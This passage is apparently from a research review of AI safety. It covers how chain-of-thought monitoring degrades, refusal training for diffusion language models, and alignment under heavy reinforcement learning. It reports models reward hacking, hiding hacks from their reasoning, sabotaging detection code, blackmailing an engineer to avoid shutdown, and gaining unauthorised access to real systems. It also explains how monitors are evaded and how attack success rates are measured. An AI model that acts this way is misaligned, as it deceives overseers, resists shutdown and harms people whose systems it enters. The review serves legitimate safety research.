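| **All except instruction-following** | +0.12 | +0.05 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the best of several noisy scores tends to beat the starting score even if training has no effect. Still, the choice of data clearly mattered. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's peak score from 0.542 to 0.639, and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566. Training the larger model on science alone made it harder to monitor on code.

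Improvements in monitoring were only weakly related to improvements in performance, and in some areas the two moved in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues attribute the monitoring gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the models relied more on what they had written, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the models mention relevant facts more often without making the writing more necessary.

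They also found that monitorability was lower on harder test questions. This is compatible with the serial-depth argument. A hard question forces a model to work out in writing what it can't work out internally, but noticing a hint takes almost no work. The model can therefore follow a hint without writing about it, however long the rest of its reasoning is.

The results are worse when the reward depends on the reasoning. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which the reward was calculated with access to the model's reasoning. That reasoning omitted 11.2% of the model's reward hacks (exploits that earn reward without doing the task properly) at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became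 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, how often the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

Training can affect a model's written reasoning even when the reward depends only on its outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

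Developers can also grade a model's reasoning by accident during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that it had done this with some models and concluded that it was unlikely to have caused much harm. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

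The effect of reinforcement learning on monitoring therefore depends less on the amount of training than on which parts of the model's output are used to calculate the reward and which tasks the training covers. Keeping the reasoning separate from the output that developers supervise is getting harder. Pachocki notes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with calls to software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions.

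### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the serial-depth argument became the subject of a public dispute over a leading commercial model. On September 1, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, the technique behind looped transformers. The report relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning that a model does in its activations, where people can't read it.

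Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He thought Astra's unwritten reasoning was probably still limited. He was more worried that OpenAI or its competitors would keep adding loops until models reasoned almost entirely in activations.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same statement. OpenAI has not confirmed the looped design, which only one source has reported, and outsiders cannot check the company's claim about depth.

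The two are compatible because the serial-depth argument depends on the total number of layer applications, not on how a model reaches it. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (an illustrative number), a model that looped 60 layers four times would have twice the depth, at 240. By this measure, it would be no harder to monitor than an ordinary transformer with 240 layers. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still considered the direction worrying.

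In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including all three men, asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that a European Union code of practice turns this request into a report that developers file with the EU's AI Office.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

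Whatever its architecture, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, the company's safety report on it, that Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information in standard evaluations. Astra also writes fewer reasoning tokens, which by itself leaves a monitor with less evidence. On some tests, though, monitorability stayed almost perfect.

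OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The monitors it deploys see both, and these held up better than monitors that read the reasoning alone. A monitor that sees actions can catch an agent deleting files or sending money even if the agent's reasoning is uninformative. Actions help much less in detecting a model that deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate error can look like an ordinary one.

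The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much Astra can do without written reasoning. It used a time horizon, as Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does across 43 benchmarks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. AISI estimated Astra's 50% time horizon for mathematics at about 30 minutes, far above the earlier trend. It warned that this figure might be too high if some of the test problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

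One result from the system card supports the original argument. When Astra worked on an extra mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. So hard enough calculations still seem to leave traces in the text, although they now have to be harder than before to do so.

OpenAI also says that similar declines in later models would soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, who was working at OpenAI at the time, attributes the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct pressure on its reasoning. If he is right, the drop is worse news for monitoring than one caused by a design choice, which a developer could reverse.

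### Better prediction, less writing

Korbak's explanation fits a pattern that predates Astra. Researchers measure how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity, which is calculated from the average pretraining penalty:

perplexity = exp(average penalty per token)

An average penalty of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2.

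*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to finished models that can do more without written reasoning. This may be partly because human text often leaves out the working. To predict the "391" in "17 × 23 = 391", a model has to do the multiplication in a single pass. Training a model to predict text better may therefore also train it to reason without writing out the steps.

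This is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity are usually newer and larger, so other improvements may explain part of it. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after studying pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It used two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model performs without written reasoning, which improves with lower perplexity and some architecture changes. The second is how well a model can shape its own written reasoning, which reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

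The first of these results exposes a weakness in the serial-depth argument. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in one pass, but not how much it can achieve with them. If a 60-layer model needs 200 steps to solve a problem, it has to write three intermediate tokens along the way. If training then teaches it to solve the problem in 50 steps, it no longer needs to write those tokens, just as if someone had looped its layers four times. Keeping the architecture fixed would therefore not be enough to preserve monitoring.

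Architecture can still make the decline steeper. draganover argues that looping further increases what a model can do without text, and recommends that all leading developers publish how their models' unwritten time horizons relate to perplexity. Outsiders could then check whether a new model does more without text than the trend predicts for its perplexity, which would suggest that something else, such as a change of architecture, had contributed.

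Independent tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's tests of leading models before release. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Some researchers hope to reverse the decline with an extra stage of post-training. If this stage rewards reasoning in which a monitor detects what it is meant to detect, the model might learn to satisfy that particular monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, using no monitor or labelled examples.

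They measure informativeness as mutual information, which for a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O is

I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model cheats on a task half the time, so someone who sees only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. If a reader can always tell from the reasoning whether the model will cheat, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reader can predict this correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning looks the same whether or not the model cheats, the mutual information is 0.

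The method builds on *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which proved that some mutual information between the reasoning and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to extract it. Reasoning written in a code the monitor doesn't know could predict the output perfectly and still be useless for monitoring.

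Bakker and Anwar first tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models whose reasoning was undamaged, it also made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe replies and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

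However, a model could take a shortcut by ending its reasoning with "I'll answer B", which fully reveals the answer but gives no reason for choosing it. That would help a monitor detect whether a reply will be harmful, but not whether a wrong answer was deliberate. The full *Monitorability Is Trainable* paper requires such training to improve the least monitorable cases as well as the average, preserve useful abilities and avoid helping the model evade monitors. It acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee the last requirement. Leaving the monitor out of training helps, because the model then has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

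*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a monitor during training. A fixed language model reads the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and predicts whether a particular behaviour will occur. In a separate call, the same language model checks the answer for that behaviour without seeing the reasoning. The model being trained receives 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts the behaviour, 0 if it correctly predicts its absence, and −2 if the prediction is wrong.

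With these values, a model that deliberately answers wrongly and makes this clear in its reasoning earns 4 points, while one that answers honestly earns at most 0. On its own, this reward therefore favours open misbehaviour over good behaviour. The recipe has no separate reward for accuracy, and according to the paper, nothing in it guarantees that general accuracy will survive. A developer would probably have to combine the recipe with other training that rewards correct answers.

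Either kind of training makes a model more likely to write informative reasoning, but a model that can complete a task in its activations will still be able to do so without writing its reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to combine reading written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, but these monitors would again face the difficulties of decoding latent states.

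## What changes when text is not generated from left to right?

Monitoring a model's reasoning relies on the assumption that the model wrote the reasoning before the answer. This can be false for text-diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several passes and so could settle on an answer before writing the reasoning that appears above it. The order of writing also matters for training, because standard preference training multiplies token probabilities from left to right and refusal training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply.

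### Filling in the blanks

To train a masked diffusion model, the developer picks a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1 for each passage, hides each token with that probability, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. The penalty is

L = E[(1/λ) Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible text)]

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by λ makes up for the tokens that stayed visible. Suppose λ is 0.5, two of four tokens are hidden, and the model gives the right words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The penalties of 0.69 and 1.39 add up to 2.08, and dividing by 0.5 gives 4.16 as an estimate for the whole passage.

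When the model writes, it predicts a word for every gap on each pass, and the software keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident ones. Here is how a model might answer a question about the capital of France in two passes:

| Pass | Text so far | Likeliest word for each gap | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | □ □ □ □ | The (0.8), city (0.4), is (0.7), Paris (0.9) | The, Paris |
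| **2** | The □ □ Paris | capital (0.9), is (0.95) | capital, is |

Keeping all four words on the first pass would have been faster, but the answer would have been "The city is Paris".

The order in which a diffusion model fills positions can greatly affect its accuracy. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Dream on school mathematics problems, filling one token per pass. Dream got 8% right when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% under two rules that prioritized positions where it was confident. In practice, the order is often close to left to right. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found that the average position of newly filled tokens in another model, LLaDA, rose almost in a straight line from pass to pass.

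### From LLaDA to DiffusionGemma

Two open models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion, became the usual test cases for safety research in 2025. LLaDA's developers pretrained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model.

In June 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma, which generates text up to four times faster, according to *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026). Google made it by fine-tuning a 25.2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, using less than 10% of that model's training budget, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 processor. It can still write from left to right with only slightly worse results.

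Diffusion can also speed up a left-to-right model without replacing it. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, which uses diffusion only to draw several tokens at once from an ordinary model's distribution. With 8 billion parameters, Uno beat DiffusionGemma and the proprietary diffusion model Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and long-context reasoning. The underlying model still gives exact probabilities, so standard preference training should work on it unchanged.

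The field may also move away from masking. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes a comeback of designs that use continuous values instead of masking and unmasking tokens. Safety training that relies on masking would have to be adapted to these designs.

### Preference training without exact probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs the probabilities of whole replies. These are hard to compute for a diffusion model because it can generate the same reply in many orders, and different orders may give different probabilities.

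Suppose a model fills in "New York" one word at a time, in either order. If it fills in "New" with probability 0.5 and then "York" with probability 0.8, the product is 0.4. If it fills in "York" first with probability 0.4 and then "New" with probability 0.5, the product is 0.2. If both orders are equally likely, the reply's true probability is the average, 0.3. A ten-token reply has about 3.6 million possible orders, which is too many to average over in practice.

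Developers use a lower bound instead:

B(y) = E[(1/λ) Σ log p(yᵢ | visible text)] ≤ log π(y)

The bound is the training penalty with its sign reversed. In the example, it equals the average of log 0.4 and log 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.28, slightly below the true 0.3. Developers estimate the bound by hiding random parts of the reply and averaging the results.

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these estimates in DPO. They considered the gap between the bound and the true value negligible in a well-trained model, but found sampling noise to be a serious problem. The noise also biases the loss, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the preference score. If the true score is 0, the loss should be 0.69, but if the estimates are 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average loss is 1.13.

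Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) takes more samples and gives each its own masking rate, rather than using one rate and varying which words are hidden. It also hides the same words from the model in training and the reference model that DPO compares it with. If a sample hides the hardest words, both models' likelihood estimates fall together and the difference between them changes little.

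| Samples per estimate | Masking rates | Same hidden words for both models | Variance of preference score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1% |
| **4** | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4% |
| **4** | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8% |
| **4** | 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0% |
| **8** | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3% |

Using different hidden words multiplied the variance by about a thousand, but the GSM8K score fell by less than one point, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies, rose from 13.9 to 15.6. Variance therefore isn't the only thing that limits the results.

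Applying the method to LLaDA with eight samples and 350,000 preference pairs produced LLaDA 1.5. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 83.3%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 62.2 to 66.2. The training used less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. DPO therefore works on diffusion models once it is adapted to them, though these benchmarks measure usefulness rather than safety.

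Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, because its penalty on drift from the starting model also compares the probabilities of whole replies. Zhu and colleagues point out that their techniques apply to reinforcement learning too. Newer methods train on the sequence of passes as well as the finished text, partly because a later pass can spoil a useful earlier prediction. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes three of these methods. MDPO and TraceRL optimise the whole sequence, while d-TreeRPO explores branching sequences and passes checkable rewards back to individual steps. Google used reinforcement learning in the second stage of DiffusionGemma's training to improve quality and speed together.

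### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training can depend too heavily on the first few words of a reply, a weakness researchers first studied in left-to-right models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma began their replies to about 96% of harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". When they made the base models, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, almost as low as for the aligned models.

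They also compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful reply. The predictions differed strongly for the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. As a result, little stops a harmful reply once it gets past its opening without a refusal.

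Later work on left-to-right models has extended the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 by an average of 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful reply continues, but only at inserted tokens of the kind that normally open a reply. So the model may still represent the harm even when its training no longer makes it refuse.

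### First in the reply or first to be written?

A left-to-right model writes the first words of a reply first. A diffusion model can fill position 90 on its first pass and leave position 1 empty until much later. If training only makes "I cannot" more likely at position 1, the refusal may therefore come too late, after the model has filled later positions with parts of a harmful answer.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a refusal's timing from that of its position in *Beyond Token Positions*. Before the first pass, they placed a refusal in an otherwise empty reply. On the LLaDA base model, the rate of harmful replies fell from 86% to 8% with the refusal at the start, and to 42% with it three quarters of the way through. They conclude that early passes affect safety wherever the words appear. The evidence from the Dream model is weaker, since the rate fell from 66% to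 11% with the refusal at the start but only to 60% with the later refusal.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of shallowness in LLaDA by comparing aligned and base models at each step. Their predictions differed most in the earliest steps, and the difference faded quickly whether the model filled positions from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Qi and colleagues' finding therefore seems to carry over, but it applies to the first generation steps as well as to the first words of the text.

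Researchers disagree about which positions in a reply matter most. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle matters more than the start, because phrases inserted in the middle led LLaDA to produce more harmful replies. But they used different phrases in the two positions, so wording could explain the difference. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the same phrase at every position and found the strongest effect at the start.

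Unsafe replies often come close to being refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the top prediction for some early position at some point during generation, but the model kept one in only 4% of them, compared with 98% of safe replies. A refusal word remained the top prediction for an average of 21 steps in safe replies and 7 in unsafe ones.

### Safety training for any order

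A2D, a method from Jeung and colleagues, trains a model to refuse at every position instead of only at the beginning. It hides random tokens in harmful replies and trains the model to fill each gap with the end-of-text token. On safe replies, the model learns to restore the original words. Because the share of hidden tokens varies, the model learns to stop both early and late in generation.

They compared A2D with ordinary refusal training and with VRPO applied to safety preferences. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged across direct requests and four kinds of attack.

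| Model | No extra training | Refusal training | VRPO | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaDA** | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| **LLaDA 1.5** | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| **Dream** | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

LLaDA 1.5 started out hardly safer than LLaDA, so its general preference training had done little for safety. Standard refusal training also helped little. It lowered the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models only from 82.9% to 79.6% on LLaDA, while VRPO lowered it to 45.0% and A2D to 1.3%. The methods used different training data, so the differences in results don't come purely from the methods themselves.

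A2D lowered LLaDA's mathematics score by less than one point, compared with more than four for refusal training. With A2D, LLaDA refused none of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. But on 70 longer harmless prompts, A2D reduced LLaDA's compliance from 55.7% to 47.1%, while refusal training reduced it to 25.7%.

Xie and colleagues took a different approach with MOSA, which uses reinforcement learning to train LLaDA to put a refusal between tokens 20 and 60. The refusal also ends the text, which limits how much harmful content the model produces if the opening complies with the request. For comparison, they trained a second copy of LLaDA in the same way but targeted the opening tokens. Averaged over eight attacks on one benchmark, the attack success rate was 73% for the original model, 30% for the copy trained on its opening tokens and 7% for MOSA.

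This is good evidence that the position of the training target matters, because the two copies differed in little else. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 69.8% to 68.3%. But MOSA trained only on harmful questions, and tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also improved safety without training, by changing the software that decides which words to keep. Their version keeps a refusal word once the signal to refuse has lasted three steps and outweighs signs of compliance. This lowered the success rate of the harmful requests in HarmBench from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream, with almost no effect on performance in mathematics. The improvement is much smaller than with A2D or MOSA, but the method can be added to a finished model.

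Attack success rates can be compared reliably only within a study. For the same LLaDA model, attack and set of requests, Jeung and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.1% before any defence, while Wang, Shi and colleagues measured 8.6%. Reply length may explain part of the difference, since Jeung and colleagues found that longer replies made attacks on the undefended model more successful.

### Sparse autoencoders for hidden and visible words

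Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a similar adjustment. In a diffusion model, the activation at a visible position represents a known word in context, while the activation at a hidden position represents a prediction of a missing one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of position at six layers of Dream and LLaDA. For comparison, they trained SAEs of the same size on two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

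The SAEs reconstructed the diffusion models' activations well, and some features had clear meanings, such as mentions of the Internet of Things. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions normally makes the model's predictions worse, but in early layers of the diffusion models, SAEs with few active features made them better. This improvement doesn't prove that the SAEs were more accurate, because a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged.

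Steering also worked. The researchers added a feature's direction to Dream at every position on each of 30 passes, then scored the output on how much of the intended concept appeared and how fluent the text was. Dream scored higher than Qwen2.5 at five of the six layers. Its best score was 0.38, at the deepest layer, while Qwen2.5's best was 0.15. But Dream's advantage may come from the repeated steering rather than from better features. The tests also used neutral text and ordinary concepts, so they don't show whether adding a refusal direction would make a diffusion model refuse.

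SAEs trained on Dream's base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. This exception matters in practice because steering worked best at that layer.

Changing activations also complicate the use of probes and other monitors on diffusion models. In a left-to-right transformer, the activations at a token stay fixed once the model has processed it. In Dream, a diffusion model, features in the deep layers kept changing after a word was in place, because the model was still filling in text on both sides of it. A probe for a diffusion model therefore has to be fitted and tested for particular passes as well as particular layers and positions.

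## What survives when reinforcement learning does most of the training?

Heavy reinforcement learning (RL) can leave a language model's architecture unchanged, but it changes which behaviour training rewards. A model post-trained mostly on coding and other tool-using tasks may pick up habits that its safety training, which often uses conversations, doesn't affect. Agents such as AlphaZero are a more extreme case, because they learn everything through RL.

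### Learning to cheat, then learning worse

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack, which means earning reward without doing the task properly. They told a pretrained Anthropic model about some hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One hack makes a program exit with a success code before any test has run, so the grader records a pass.

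The model learned the hacks, but it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers.

After they applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts through software tools over many steps. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

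More varied safety training fixed much of the problem, and so did preventing the hacking. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked almost every time, but other misalignment fell by 75–90%, perhaps because the model no longer learned to associate hacking with being a bad actor. The study shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the hacks and chose environments where the hacks worked.

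### Why did Claude 4 resort to blackmail?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar gap between chat and agentic behaviour, apparently with a different cause. In tests using fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had left a gap and the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

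They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 was chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used in chat. Further reinforcement learning improved the models' behavior on these tests, which counts against the first two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

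In one case reinforcement learning had taught the model to misbehave, and in the other the safety training had not covered the situation. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found another source of blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The behaviour came largely from the teacher model that had written the example replies. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. A developer who sees blackmail in a model trained mostly with reinforcement learning therefore can't assume that this training caused it.

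### Teaching reasons instead of actions

To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 only on the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

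| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | – | 22% |
| **Similar dilemmas, good behaviour** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning** | About 30 million | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | About 85 million | About 1% |
| **Advice to users facing dilemmas** | 3 million | About 1% |

To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction while generating them, such as a description of an AI strongly opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The model resisted the temptation to misbehave in both sets of replies, but it explained its choice more in terms of its values in the replies generated with the instruction.

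The last row is the most interesting because its training looks least like the test. A user describes a dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. This smaller dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to its starting rate.

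Training a model on near copies of a test makes the test a worse guide to how the model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If Anthropic had relied on the blackmail test, it would no longer have detected the problem, even though most of it remained.

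Even a superficial change to the reinforcement learning helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat environments with harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, but test scores still improved faster than with the plain chat environments. Making safety data look more like agentic work is therefore worthwhile even when the underlying task is still a conversation.

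### Does the effect last through reinforcement learning?

Developers can also intervene before any fine-tuning, by training the model on documents about how an AI should behave. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to match the tests. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model trained on such documents, it kept its advantage over a model trained without them.

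OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, a second on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

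On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version without extra documents. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the version trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. On agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

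Anthropic's documents described a character and its reasons, and its later fine-tuning included some safety data. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between two actions in particular scenarios. The studies also used different reinforcement learning, which matters more for RL-heavy models. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used environments meant to make the model harmless, which pushed it in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning gave no safety signal at all. Neither experiment shows whether the effects of documents about character and reasons would last through a long period of reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability.

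Anthropic's released models provide some evidence on this. The company has used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Those models' training also changed in other ways, so the result can't be credited to the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

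### When does alignment training generalise?

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a more pessimistic view of alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also lists recent unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

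Some of this behaviour has occurred outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and another during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't measure how the released products behave. But they show that Claude's good scores on blackmail tests were not enough to predict how it would act when pursuing a technical goal.

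*Teaching Claude Why* and Lindsey's statement are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found poor generalisation when they trained on near copies of the test. Their better results came from a few datasets they found by trying many variants, so success with the best of them doesn't mean that average alignment training will transfer.

Part of the difference may come from what the model already knows when fine-tuning begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A set of good examples usually fits many possible rules, and the earlier documents seem to influence which rule the model learns from the examples. If so, examples that come with reasons should generalise better because the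 reasons exclude some of the wrong rules. This would explain the results in the table above, but the researchers don't have a full account of the mechanism.

Fixes for narrow, measurable failures can also work reasonably well outside the setting they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from development, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these failures already had public benchmarks to guide the work, and developers have no benchmark for a failure that nobody has described.

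Developers still lack a way to predict the outcome before training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If the framework works for large production runs, developers could remove the pressure that produces reward hacking or deception instead of relying on later safety training to generalize broadly enough.

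### What post-training changes inside the network

Behavioural tests can't show whether safety training changed how a model recognises harm or only what it does next. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each layer, they trained probes to detect harmful requests in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. They also measured how much each addition raises the scores of refusal words relative to words of compliance:

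refusal writing = (refusal evidence after the addition) − (refusal evidence before it)

If a block raises refusal evidence by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2, the difference between the two. A block that raised both by 3 would score 0, because it makes the model more reluctant in general without responding to harm.

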